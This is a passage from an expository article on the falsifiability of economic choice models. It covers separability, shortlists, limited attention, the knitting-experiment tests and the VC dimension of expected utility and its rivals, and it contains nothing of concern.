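Maurice's choices raised this problem, so Boland's conclusion is partly right. But the problem comes from the freedom to redescribe the options, not from the logic of "there is" claims. Three choices can refute the hypothesis once the description is fixed.

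The claim that people maximise something is similar to Newton's laws with unrestricted forces. Dale (2022) proves in *The Model Theory of Falsification* that if forces may take any form, Newton's laws fit every finite record of positions, velocities and accelerations that some smooth motion could produce. If we add the hypothesis that no force acts on a particle, then after two sightings the particle must stay on the line through both positions, and every later sighting could refute the hypothesis. The claim that people maximise something likewise becomes testable when the modeller specifies what the options are.

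### Whether untestable axioms do any harm

Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that a utility function exists. The usual additional axiom is separability, which requires a list of options, possibly endless, such that whenever a person prefers *y* to *x*, some option on the list is at least as good as *x* and no better than *y*. The lexicographic shopper violates it. Any basket that ranks between (*a*, 0) and (*a*, 1) contains exactly *a* units of tea, so the list would need a different basket for every real number *a*, which is more than even an endless list can contain.

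Itzhak Gilboa defends the separability axiom by arguing that no observation could refute it, so it doesn't restrict the theory. He calls the axiom "a price we have to pay" for using a convenient mathematical model. Dale makes this argument exact by proving that separability adds no refutable implications to any theory of preference expressible in first-order logic. First-order logic allows "for all options" and "there is an option" but not "there is a set of options".

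If a finite set of observations fits such a theory, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem of logic guarantees that it also fits a version of the theory in which one can list all the options. That version satisfies separability, because the list of all options is the list that the axiom requires. So any finite set of observations that fits the theory without separability also fits it with separability.

The proof depends on discarding all but a countable set of options. Suppose a modeller assumes that the options include every basket with real-number amounts of tea and coffee, and that a shopper always prefers the basket with more tea or, when the tea is equal, the one with more coffee. A shopper could satisfy these assumptions, but they contradict separability, so adding that axiom would exclude every possible record. Dale's theorem doesn't apply, because its language contains only the preference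 relation and so cannot name all these baskets. Separability excludes no further records when added to the ordinary axioms, but an axiom that is untestable on its own can still exclude records when combined with other assumptions.

Dekel and Lipman warn that an axiom that looks like a mere simplification can rule out plausible behaviour when combined with another axiom. In Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation, the independence axiom and an axiom about how people rank menus together exclude some plausible responses to temptation that the menu axiom alone allows. This is easy to miss because the model's content seems to come from the menu axiom, with independence added for convenience. Unlike separability, independence is testable, but in both cases one has to check the whole set of axioms.

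In a debate with Milton Friedman, who held that a theory's assumptions need not be true, Paul Samuelson argued that a successful test supports only the testable part of a theory. As Chambers and colleagues reconstruct the argument, economists should therefore adopt the weaker theory that contains only this part. Samuelson's argument is a good reason not to believe that people have utility functions merely because their choices are consistent. It is a weaker reason to stop using utility functions, because they are useful and dropping them would not make the theory more accurate about choices.

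### Choosing between models with the same content

Two models can also allow the same behaviour for different reasons. Dekel and Lipman compare two models of a dieter who can commit in advance to a healthy dish or a fattening one, or leave the choice open. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the dieter expects to resist temptation with some effort. In Dekel and Lipman's own model, the dieter expects to give in with some probability. Suppose the healthy dish is worth 10 and the fattening one 0, the effort of resisting lowers the dieter's payoff by 4, and the chance of giving in is 40%.

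| | Costly self-control | Uncertain temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of committing to the healthy dish | 10 | 10 |
| Value of leaving the choice open | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Value of committing to the fattening dish | 0 | 0 |
| Choice at lunch, if left open | Always healthy | Healthy 60% of the time |

For these two dishes, the models have the same consistent set if the observer sees only how the dieter ranks committing to one dish, committing to the other, and leaving the choice open. Of the 13 possible rankings, counting ties, both models allow the 7 in which leaving the choice open is no better than one commitment and no worse than the other. The observer could distinguish the models by also seeing what the dieter eats at lunch.

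Dekel and Lipman describe another pair of models that no choice between bets would distinguish. Suppose a bet pays *x* in one state of the world and *y* in another, and a person values it at *x*/4 + 3*y*/4. The person may think the second state is three times as likely as the first, or may think the states are equally likely but value money three times as much in the second. Both explanations imply the same formula, and therefore the same choices.

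Dekel and Lipman would use the version with unequal probabilities, because it keeps a convenient theorem about risk. Suppose a person prefers a bet that pays 0 in the first state and 2 in the second to a payment of 1 in both. If the states are equally likely, the person prefers the riskier option with the same average payment, even though their utility is linear in money within each state. If the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, the bet simply pays more on average. Dekel and Lipman would keep this version even if a psychologist could measure utility and show that the other version was true.

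Dekel and Lipman also value a plausible story about how people decide, because it gives economists more reason to trust a model's predictions about choices not yet observed and makes the model easier to use. They imagine a black box that perfectly predicts a person's choice from any set of options. An economist using it to design the best auction would have to try every possible auction, because the box doesn't show why people choose as they do.

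Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give such considerations a smaller role. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that a theory inspired by evidence other than choices either makes new predictions about choices or adds nothing. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes their conclusion that "the testable implications of a theory are its content". The blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes a passage in which they say that only choices, not a physical examination, can reveal a person's aversion to risk. A post on Econlib (2006) agrees that findings about one subject can't contradict a theory about another, just as a study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers. But it argues that Gul and Pesendorfer take this point too far.

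Dekel and Lipman agree that evidence about the brain cannot refute a model of choice, but they think other evidence can help economists choose between models when data on choices are scarce. Suppose one model implies that a line in the description of an insurance policy affects whether people buy it. If a camera shows that buyers never look at that line, economists have reason to doubt the model before they have enough data on purchases to test it. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument doesn't exclude this use, since the models make different predictions about choices and the camera evidence only helps an economist guess which will turn out right. Their argument is strongest when two models make the same predictions about every possible choice, as in the example with the two probabilities, because no evidence about the person could then improve a prediction about those choices.

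Schipper objects that even standard economics needs more than choices to define welfare. Gul and Pesendorfer define what is better for a person as what that person chooses. But a machine can reproduce any finite record of a person's choices, so on this definition the machine has welfare too, which Schipper thinks most economists would find absurd. The objection has less force against Gul and Pesendorfer than against economists who use choices to judge what is good for people, because Gul and Pesendorfer, as Dekel and Lipman report, treat welfare economics as a source of predictions. For example, if everyone would prefer a different institution, Gul and Pesendorfer ask why people have not adopted it.

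## Several rationales, shortlists and limited attention

People's choices from menus often fit no fixed ranking, and economists have proposed many models to explain them. Two of the simplest are empty because they allow any pattern of choices. One lets the person use a different ranking for every menu. The other keeps a single ranking but lets the person overlook options, so an observer can explain any pick by supposing that the person noticed nothing else.

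The second proposal also prevents an observer from learning anything about the ranking. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that without a restriction on attention, any ranking can account for any choices. Someone who always takes tea may like it best, or may like it least and never notice the other drinks. Carpentiere and Petralia (2023), in *Identification of consideration sets from choice data*, therefore define such models as ones that limit what a person might notice on each menu, so that some choice functions do not fit.

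### Counting the rankings

Kalai and colleagues keep the idea of several rankings but count how many a choice function needs. With *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough. To see why, let *b* be any option except the one the person takes from the full set. Each of the other *N* − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If the person takes something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the pick. If the person takes *b*, the menu cannot be the full set, so it lacks some option *x*. The ranking with *x* first and *b* second then explains the pick.

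With three drinks, two rankings are therefore enough for all 24 choice functions, so a model that allows two is empty. With four options the model is falsifiable. For example, it rules out a person who takes *w* from {*w*, *x*, *y*, *z*}, *y* from {*w*, *x*, *y*}, *z* from {*w*, *y*, *z*} and *x* from {*w*, *x*, *z*}. One of the two rankings must put *w* first. The other cannot also put *w* first, because the person would then take *w* from every menu that contains it. If the other ranking puts *x* first, the person can take only *w* or *x* from {*w*, *x*, *y*}, but this person takes *y*. Putting *y* first fails in the same way for {*w*, *y*, *z*}, and putting *z* first fails for {*w*, *x*, *z*}.

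Some set of rankings always fits, so Kalai and colleagues look at the smallest number of rankings an explanation needs. The larger that number, the less meaningful they consider the explanation. They prove that the share of choice functions needing fewer than *N* − 1 rankings goes to zero as the number of options, *N*, grows, so a choice function that needs only a few is unusual. The table applies their results to 100 options.

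| Rule for choosing | Rankings needed with 100 options |
|---|---|
| Switch rankings when frog's legs are on the menu | 2 |
| Take the second-best option | 7 |
| Take the best candidate from whichever of ten fields has the most candidates | 10 |
| Take the median option (menus of odd size only) | Between 41 and 91 |
| Almost any choice function | 99 |

The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices depends only on the choices, however many criteria the person has in mind. Suppose someone takes the most ethical option available if it is ethical enough, and otherwise takes whatever is best for themselves. These choices can be explained by a single ranking that puts the sufficiently ethical options on top, from most to least ethical, and the rest below them, in order of self-interest.

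Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rankings is a crude measure. A guest who always takes the second-largest piece of cake follows a very simple rule, but explaining the guest's choices among 100 pieces would take seven rankings. Two rankings seem a good explanation of the diner's choices partly because it is easy to say when each one applies, but the number of rankings does not reflect this.

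### Two criteria in a fixed order

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti restrict how a person may use several criteria. The person applies the same two criteria, in the same order, to every menu. Each criterion may leave some pairs of options uncompared, but if *x* beats *y* on a criterion, then *y* does not beat *x* on it. The person first removes every option that another option on the menu beats on the first criterion, which leaves a shortlist. The person then removes every option that another option on the shortlist beats on the second. Exactly one option must remain, and the person chooses it. Manzini and Mariotti call this a rational shortlist method.

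In one example, an arbitrator chooses among three allocations, *a*, *b* and *c*. Under the first criterion, one allocation beats another if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. This criterion ranks *c* above *a* but doesn't rank the other pairs. The second criterion, fairness, ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*.

| Menu | Shortlist | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a* |
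| *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* | *b* |
| *a*, *c* | *c* | *c* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* | *b* |

The choices from pairs form a circle, which no fixed ranking allows. Such circles are common in some experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64% of subjects made circular choices among three options at least once. They also cite a study of grey jays that had to go down a tube to fetch raisins. All the birds preferred one raisin 28 cm away to two 42 cm away, and two 42 cm away to three 56 cm away, but none preferred the one raisin to the three.

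Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function on all menus fits the shortlist model if and only if it satisfies two conditions. The first is the expansion condition from Brandt and Dong's model, which requires an option that wins on each of two menus to win on the two combined. The second is Weak WARP, a weaker form of the weak axiom. If a person takes *x* both from {*x*, *y*} and from some large menu that contains *y*, they never take *y* from a smaller menu that contains both options and is part of the large one. For example, someone who chooses steak over fish when these are the only dishes, and also chooses steak when the menu adds a long list of pizzas, does not choose fish when it adds only a few of those pizzas.

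With three options, one can count the choice functions that fit by comparing the pick from the full set with the picks from pairs.

| Pattern | Choice functions | Fits a fixed ranking | Fits a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pick from the full set wins both its pairs | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| The picks from pairs form a circle | 6 | No | Yes |
| Some other option wins both its pairs | 12 | No | No |

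Shortlists therefore allow 12 of the 24. To see why they exclude the last pattern, suppose that tea wins both its pairs but the person takes coffee from the full set. Since tea wins against coffee, the first criterion that separates them must favour tea, so coffee would be removed before it could remove tea. The same is true of juice, so tea would survive both rounds and the person would have to take it.

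The same argument works for any number of criteria in a fixed order. Manzini and Mariotti note that even an unlimited number of criteria cannot explain every choice function. In Kalai and colleagues' model, by contrast, two complete rankings are enough to explain all 24 if the person may switch between them freely.

### Limited attention

Masatlioglu and colleagues keep a single ranking but let the person overlook some options. The person notices at least one option on each menu and chooses the best of those they notice. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an overlooked option from the menu doesn't change which options the person notices. They call a pattern of attention with this property an attention filter. A shopper who considers only the three cheapest suppliers has one, because the shopper would consider the same three if a more expensive supplier closed. So does someone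 who doesn't know that a product exists, since they cannot react when it disappears.

This restriction lets an observer learn about the ranking. Suppose a person takes *x* from a menu but takes something else when *y* is removed. The person must have noticed *y*, since removing an overlooked option would have changed nothing. They took *x* anyway, so they prefer *x* to *y*. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a choice function on all menus fits the model if and only if the preferences revealed in this way contain no cycle.

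They also express the condition as a weaker form of the weak axiom. Every set of options *S* must contain an option *x*\* that the person picks from any menu containing it, provided that the pick from that menu lies in *S* and would change if *x*\* were removed. The last requirement weakens the axiom by restricting it to menus where the person noticed *x*\*.

With three options, the limited-attention model is empty because it fits all 24 choice functions, including the 12 that shortlists exclude. The model fits any of them if the person ranks their pick from the full set first, notices everything in the full set, and notices only their pick in each pair. The restriction doesn't apply to the full set, where nothing goes unnoticed. It holds for pairs because removing the overlooked option leaves only the option the person already noticed.

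Those 12 include the choices of the diner who dislikes frog's legs. Limited attention can explain them if the diner prefers steak to chicken but notices steak only when frog's legs are also available. Psychologists and marketing researchers have often found such choices, where adding an unwanted option changes which of the others a person takes. They call this the attraction effect.

With a fourth option, the model becomes falsifiable. Four choices are enough to refute it:

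| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | Tea |
| Tea, juice | Juice |
| Tea, coffee, milk | Coffee |
| Coffee, milk | Milk |

Removing coffee from the first menu changes the pick, so the person prefers tea to coffee. Removing tea from the third menu also changes the pick, so the person prefers coffee to tea.

With three options, limited attention allows every choice function that a shortlist allows, but in general neither model contains the other. Suppose a person chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} and from {*x*, *y*, *a*, *b*}, but chooses *y* from {*x*, *y*, *a*}. These choices violate Weak WARP, so no shortlist can produce them. Limited attention can produce them if the person prefers *y* to *x* but notices *y* only when exactly one of *a* and *b* is present.

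Masatlioglu and colleagues also construct a shortlisting rule whose choices are inconsistent with limited attention. On the first criterion, *t* beats *y*, *y* beats *x*, and *z* beats both *x* and *s*. The second criterion ranks the options in the order *s*, *x*, *y*, *z*, *t*.

| Choice | Choice after removing one option | Preference revealed under limited attention |
|---|---|---|
| *z* from {*y*, *z*, *t*} | *y* from {*y*, *z*} | *z* over *t* |
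| *t* from {*x*, *y*, *t*} | *x* from {*x*, *t*} | *t* over *y* |
| *y* from {*s*, *y*, *z*} | *s* from {*s*, *y*} | *y* over *z* |

The revealed preferences form a cycle because the first criterion isn't transitive: *t* beats *y* and *y* beats *x*, but *t* doesn't beat *x*. If the first criterion is transitive and the second is a complete ranking, the shortlist is an attention filter, so the limited attention model fits the choices.

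### The share of choice functions that fit

Giarlotta and colleagues counted how many of the 864 patterns of choice from four options fit each of several models. The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the share of patterns that fit each model when there are 16 options.

| Model | Three options, out of 24 | Four options, out of 864 | Share with four options | Share with 16 options, at most |
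|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | 6 | 1 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Shortlists | 12 | 11 | 1.3% | 10⁻³⁷ |
| Any number of criteria in a fixed order | 12 | 15 | 1.7% | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Weak WARP alone | 24 | 304 | 35% | 10⁻⁹ |
| Limited attention | 24 | 324 | 37.5% | 10⁻⁸ |

With four options, allowing more than two criteria adds only four choice patterns, so the shortlist model rules out behaviour mainly because it applies the criteria in a fixed order. The limited attention model allows about 30 times as many patterns as the shortlist model. A person who chose at random from each of the 11 menus would fit the limited attention model more than a third of the time.

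In *Bounded rationality is rare*, Giarlotta and colleagues prove that the share goes to zero for all of these models, and several others, as options are added. The proof relies on the models being hereditary, which means that if a model fits a person's choices from a set of options, it also fits their choices from any subset. For example, if a shortlist model fits a person's choices among 16 drinks, it also fits their choices among any four of them.

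Suppose we arrange 16 options in a four-by-four grid. Limited attention can fit all the choices only if it fits the choices within each row. It fits 3/8 of the possible patterns for one row. The rows share no menus, so it fits at most (3/8)⁴ of the patterns for all four rows, or about 2%.

The columns provide four more tests. A row and a column share only one option, so no menu of two or more lies inside both. Giarlotta and colleagues find 12 more groups of four that share at most one option with each other or with any row or column. That makes 20 groups, and (3/8)²⁰ is about 3 in a billion. With enough options, one can find any number of such groups, so the share falls towards zero.

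The argument applies to any hereditary model that rules out at least one choice function, however permissive the model seems with few options. For instance, it covers a model that allows at most ten rankings. It wouldn't work for limited attention with groups of three options, because the model fits every pattern in such a group, so each group multiplies the share of allowed patterns by 1 and leaves it unchanged.

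These figures assume that the observer sees a choice from every menu, which for 16 options means 65,519 menus of two or more.

### Testing the models on incomplete records

When some menus are unobserved, the models rule out less. With three options, an observer who sees only choices from pairs can't refute the shortlist model, because it fits all eight possible patterns of choice, whereas a fixed ranking fits six. De Clippel and Rozen show that some earlier tests of shortlists and limited attention checked only the observed menus, so they could pass people whose choices the models cannot explain.

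De Clippel and Rozen give an example with five options, here named as drinks, and six observed choices.

| Observed choices | What limited attention implies |
|---|---|
| Tea from {tea, juice, milk}, but milk from {tea, milk} | The person prefers tea to juice |
| Milk from {coffee, milk, water}, but water from {milk, water} | The person prefers milk to coffee |
| Juice from {tea, coffee, juice} | The person overlooked tea, so would take juice from {coffee, juice} |
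| Coffee from {coffee, juice, milk} | The person overlooked milk, so would take coffee from {coffee, juice} |

The last two rows contradict each other about a menu that nobody observed, so no attention filter fits. The model seems to fit if we check only the six observed menus, because the person could rank the drinks tea, juice, milk, coffee, water, and notice only their pick and the drinks below it.

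Testing can be hard even for an observer who takes the unobserved menus into account. If a person considers every option and follows a fixed ranking, each choice reveals that they like the other options less. Under limited attention, a choice may reveal only that at least one of several comparisons is true. If someone takes tea from {tea, coffee, juice, milk} but coffee from {tea, coffee}, they must prefer tea to juice or to milk, but the observer cannot tell which. The observer must then find a ranking that satisfies many of these either-or conditions together. De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing shortlists or limited attention is NP-hard, so no method can quickly test every possible record unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

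Observing certain extra menus makes the problem much easier. For shortlists, it is enough to observe every pair and every trio whose pairwise choices form a cycle. For limited attention, whenever the choices from two menus violate the weak axiom, the observer also needs the menu of options they share. In the example, the choices from {tea, coffee, juice} and {coffee, juice, milk} violate the axiom, and the missing menu is {coffee, juice}. Whichever drink the person chose from it, the observed choices would contain a direct contradiction.

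### Dresses and ponchos

In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) tested the models on data from two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In the first, 277 subjects chose from all 11 menus of two or more dresses that can be formed from a set of four knitted dresses. In the second, 336 subjects chose among five ponchos, but saw only the ten pairs, the five menus of four and the full set. All subjects received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn.

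A fixed ranking fitted 195 subjects in the first experiment and 169 in the second. Akgün and Gerasimou concentrated on the remaining 82 and 167. Besides shortlists and limited attention, they tested a model called overwhelming choice, in which a person who notices an option on a large menu also notices it on any smaller menu that contains it. To measure how permissive each model was, they tested it on 10,000 sets of random choices for each experiment.

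| Model | Subjects fitted, dresses | Random records fitted, dresses | Subjects fitted, ponchos | Random records fitted, ponchos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlists | 4 of 82 | 1.2% | 16 of 167 | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 51 of 82 | 35% | 104 of 167 | 21% |
| Limited attention | 75 of 82 | 37% | 167 of 167 | 100% |

For the dresses, where no menus are missing, shortlists and limited attention fitted the random records about as often as expected from Giarlotta and colleagues' exact counts. For the ponchos, limited attention fitted every subject and every random record. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this to the ten unobserved trios, which leave the model a lot of freedom.

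But their test gives the model more freedom than it has. Masatlioglu and colleagues require that removing an overlooked option leave attention unchanged for every menu, while the test requires this only for the observed menus. This is close to the mistake that de Clippel and Rozen warn about. The following choices among five ponchos show that the difference matters.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | *e* |
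| *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | *b* |
| *a*, *c*, *d*, *e* | *c* |
| *a*, *b*, *d*, *e* | *a* |
| *a*, *d* | *d* |
| *b*, *d* | *d* |
| *c*, *d* | *d* |

Removing any one of *a*, *b* or *c* from the full set changes the pick, so the person prefers *e* to all three. They take *b* from {*b*, *c*, *d*, *e*}, so they must have overlooked *e* there and would also take *b* from {*b*, *c*, *d*}. But they take *d* from {*b*, *d*}, so removing *c* from {*b*, *c*, *d*} changes the pick, which means they prefer *b* to *c*. By the same reasoning, they prefer *c* to *a* and *a* to *b*, so their preferences form a cycle.

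The model is therefore falsifiable on the menus in the poncho experiment. A random record has this pattern, under some labelling of the ponchos, with probability 1/64, so about 156 of the 10,000 random records should have failed for this reason alone. The model's true permissiveness is at most 98.4%. Some of the 167 subjects may also not fit the model.

The results for the dresses don't have this problem, but how the models compare depends on which subjects one counts. Akgün and Gerasimou calculated Selten's measure, the hit rate minus the permissiveness, for the 82 subjects whom a fixed ranking did not fit. Every model in the table includes a fixed ranking as a special case, so each also fits the other 195 subjects. Counting everyone changes the order:

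| Model | Selten's measure, 82 subjects | Selten's measure, all 277 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Shortlists | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Overwhelming choice | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Limited attention | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The limited attention model does best among people whose choices are already known to violate a fixed ranking. Across the whole group, it explains the choices of 75 more people than a fixed ranking does, but it allows over a third of all possible behaviour.

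Many of the 82 may have made a single mistake, since changing one choice would make a fixed ranking fit for 68% of them. Random choices would come that close at most about 2% of the time. Each of the 24 rankings has 17 records that differ from it in one choice, so at most 24 × 18 = 432 of the 20,736 possible records are within one change of a ranking. By contrast, a perfect fit to limited attention is weak evidence for that model, because random choices often fit it perfectly too. Akgün and Gerasimou apply a version of Bronars's test and find that all the perfect fits to shortlists pass it, but none of the perfect fits to limited attention or overwhelming choice do.

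A model can also fit someone's choices without revealing much about what they prefer. Suppose a person chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*, and *x* from all three. Akgün and Gerasimou list 11 combinations of a ranking and an attention filter that produce these choices. All 11 rank *x* above *y*, but the position of *z* varies.

With four dresses, the number of combinations is much larger. For each model, the researchers took the subjects whom it fitted perfectly and counted how many versions of the model fitted each subject, on average. They then discarded any version that assumed more inattention than another version with the same ranking. For shortlists, they discarded any version whose criteria made fewer comparisons than they could have.

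| Model | Versions that fit one subject | Versions left after discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlists, any criteria | 768 | 32 |
| Shortlists, transitive criteria | 24 | 4 |
| Overwhelming choice | 664 | 11 |
| Limited attention | 1,932 | 8 |

For two subjects, only one version of limited attention remained, so the method can sometimes be very informative. But when Akgün and Gerasimou looked for the fixed rankings that came closest to each of the 82 subjects' choices, they found an average of only 1.5 per subject, and usually one. An economist who wants to know which dress a subject prefers may therefore learn more from a ranking that fits all but one of the choices than from a model of attention that fits them all.

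## Expected utility and its rivals under uncertainty

Ellsberg's urn gave economists a reason to loosen subjective expected utility, just as circular choices gave them a reason to loosen the assumption of a fixed ranking. Two well-known replacements allow the pattern Ellsberg reported as well as everything expected utility allows, so each gives up some empirical content, and the question is how much.

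### Three ways to value a bet

To focus on beliefs, suppose the person is risk-neutral, meaning the utility of a payoff is the amount of money. Let *x*(*s*) be what act *x* pays in state *s*.

Under subjective expected utility, the value of *x* is its expected payoff, the sum of *p*(*s*) × *x*(*s*), where *p* is the person's single probability distribution.

Under max-min expected utility, the person has a set of probability distributions and no view about which is right. The person values *x* at its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set.

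Under Choquet expected utility, the person gives every event *E* a weight *ν*(*E*). An impossible event has weight 0, a certain event has weight 1, and adding states to an event never lowers its weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights of two separate events need not add up to the weight of the two combined. To value an act, start with its lowest payoff, then add each further step up in payoff multiplied by the weight of the event that the act pays at least that much. An act that pays $0 on red, $40 on black and $100 on yellow is worth

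40*ν*(black or yellow) + 60*ν*(yellow).

If the weights do add up, this equals the expected payoff.

In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are red, and between zero and two thirds are black. Suppose a max-min person considers every possible mixture.

| Bet | Wins $100 on | Lowest chance of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| II | Black | 0 | $0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | $33 |
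| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

This person prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects often did. Someone who maximizes Choquet expected utility, using the lowest probability of each event as its weight, gives each of the four bets the same value as this person does.

### Counting questions that cannot go wrong

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, compare the three models by their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from statistical learning theory. If an experimenter asks *k* questions, each a choice between two acts, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers. A model's VC dimension is the largest *k* for which it allows all 2ᵏ patterns on some set of *k* questions. If there is such a set for every *k*, the dimension is infinite.

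An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is linear in money faces two states, rain and no rain tomorrow, and the only unknown is the probability *p* that this person assigns to rain. Offered a choice between $100 if it rains and $30 for sure, the person takes the bet if *p* is above 0.3. Either choice fits the model, because *p* could be on either side of 0.3. Adding a second choice, between the same bet and $60 for sure, makes the model falsifiable, because no value of *p* allows someone to choose $30 over the bet but the bet over $60.

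| Probability of rain | Against $30 | Against $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | Bet | Sure amount |
| Above 0.6 | Bet | Bet |

No probability allows the remaining pattern, in which the person turns down the bet for $30 but not for $60. No other pair of questions allows all four patterns either, because each question has at most one cut-off, and two cut-offs divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most three parts. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

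With three states, the possible probabilities form a triangle, and each question divides it along a straight line. Two lines can cut the triangle into four parts, one for each pattern of answers to two questions. Three questions have eight patterns of answers, but three lines cut the triangle into at most seven parts. The dimension is therefore 2, and in general it is one less than the number of states.

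Basu and Echenique's theorem gives a figure for the dimension equal to the number of states, which is one too high. With *n* states, they offer a choice for each state between a bet that pays 1 if the state occurs and 1/*n* for sure. A person who refused all *n* bets would have to give every state a probability below 1/*n*, and the probabilities would then add up to less than 1. Leaving out one bet repairs the construction. Their main conclusion, that the dimension grows linearly with the number of states, is unaffected.

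### A proponent and a sceptic

Basu and Echenique motivate the measure with a story. Alice, a theorist, wants to convince Bob, a journal editor, that her theory fits the evidence. She cannot tamper with a subject's answers, but she chooses the questions, and Bob suspects she chose questions on which her theory could not fail. If Alice asks more questions than the VC dimension, some pattern of answers would have refuted her theory, so Bob can drop his suspicion without reading the questions.

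The table gives the largest number of questions that Alice could ask without risk if the subject is risk-neutral. The figures for expected utility include the correction above.

| Model | 2 states | 4 states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Choquet expected utility | At least 2 | At least 6 | At least 252 | At least 184,756 |
| Max-min expected utility | 2 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

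For Choquet expected utility, Basu and Echenique also give an upper limit on the dimension, which is 2ⁿ + 1 for n states, or 1,025 for ten. Bob could in principle ask for a large enough experiment, but with 20 states it would be too large for anyone to run. If the subject's utility for money were also unknown, the dimension of all three models would rise.

The Choquet figures grow so fast because the model barely restricts how the weights of two events relate unless one event contains the other. With four states, for example, there are six events of two states each. Suppose Alice asks one question about each event, offering a choice between $100 if the event occurs and $50 for sure. Ignoring ties, the models allow the following numbers of answer patterns.

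| Model | Patterns allowed, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8 |
| Max-min expected utility | 27 |
| Choquet expected utility | 64 |

The six events form three pairs of opposites. An expected-utility maximiser accepts exactly one bet from each pair, because one event must be more likely than not. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 patterns. A max-min person may also refuse both bets in a pair, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 patterns. A Choquet person may do any of these or accept both bets.

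### Axioms that well-chosen questions can avoid

On those six questions, the max-min model rules out more than the Choquet model does, even though the max-min model has infinite VC dimension. VC dimension depends only on the questions that suit Alice best, and for the max-min model, other questions suit her much better than these six.

Suppose she offers the subject four bets on the colour of a ball, which may be red, black or yellow, and the subject can accept or refuse each bet. The last four columns give each bet's expected payoff under four distributions, each written as the percentage chances of red, black and yellow.

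| Bet | Payoffs on red, black, yellow | 20, 20, 60 | 20, 40, 40 | 40, 20, 40 | 40, 40, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50, $50, −$50 | −$10 | $10 | $10 | $30 |
| B | $110, −$90, $10 | $10 | −$10 | $30 | $10 |
| C | −$90, $110, $10 | $10 | $30 | −$10 | $10 |
| D | −$30, −$30, $70 | $30 | $10 | $10 | −$10 |

Each bet loses money on average under only one of the four distributions. A max-min person refuses a bet if any distribution in their set gives it a negative expected payoff. If someone refuses A and D but accepts B and C, Alice can say that the person's set contains the first and last distributions. She can explain any other refusals in the same way. If the person accepts everything, she can use the average of the four distributions, under which every bet gains $10 on average. The max-min model therefore allows all 16 patterns of acceptance and refusal, whereas expected utility allows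 only nine.

The four distributions are the corners of a four-sided figure inside the triangle of possible probabilities, and each bet cuts off one corner. Alice can draw a figure with as many corners as she likes, so the number of questions has no limit. With two states, the probabilities lie on a line, where only the two ends of a set of distributions matter, and the dimension is 2.

The max-min model nevertheless has a representation theorem, and its axioms rule out a great deal. Two preferences can refute it. Suppose a person prefers $100 if it rains to $60 for sure, and also $100 if it stays dry to $60 for sure. Under any single distribution, the expected payoffs of the two bets add up to $100, so their lowest expected payoffs cannot add up to more than that. The model therefore can't assign both bets a value above $60.

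An empty model allows every pattern of answers to every set of questions. A model with infinite VC dimension need only allow every pattern for some set of each size, so it may still be falsifiable. Basu and Echenique point out that complete, transitive preferences have infinite VC dimension when there are infinitely many options, because Alice can ask about pairs that have no option in common. If she asks about tea or coffee, then juice or milk, and so on, the answers can't form a cycle. But if she asks about each pair from tea, coffee and juice, the three answers can form a cycle, which would refute the model.

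Bob can therefore solve the problem without more data, by reading the questions and working out whether any answers would have refuted the theory. Basu and Echenique accept that knowing how the questions were chosen can solve the problem, but only if that knowledge is precise. Another solution is to restrict the model. Limiting the number of corners in the person's set of distributions makes the dimension finite. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to dimension, because some models with a single parameter have infinite dimension.

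When the number of questions exceeds a model's finite dimension, at least one pattern of answers would refute the model. Sauer's lemma shows that as the number of questions grows further, the share of patterns that fit the model soon becomes small. With ten questions there are 1,024 patterns, of which expected utility allows at most 11 if there are two states and at most 56 if there are three.

The VC dimension also determines whether an analyst can learn to predict a person's choices. If it is finite, any version of the model that fits the person's answers to enough randomly drawn questions will very probably predict most further answers correctly. The number of answers needed does not depend on how the questions are drawn. For the max-min model with three or more states, a version that fits all the past answers may predict badly, however many there are. This is a worst-case result, so the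 model might still predict well on the questions that experimenters usually ask.

### Choosing the states after seeing the choices

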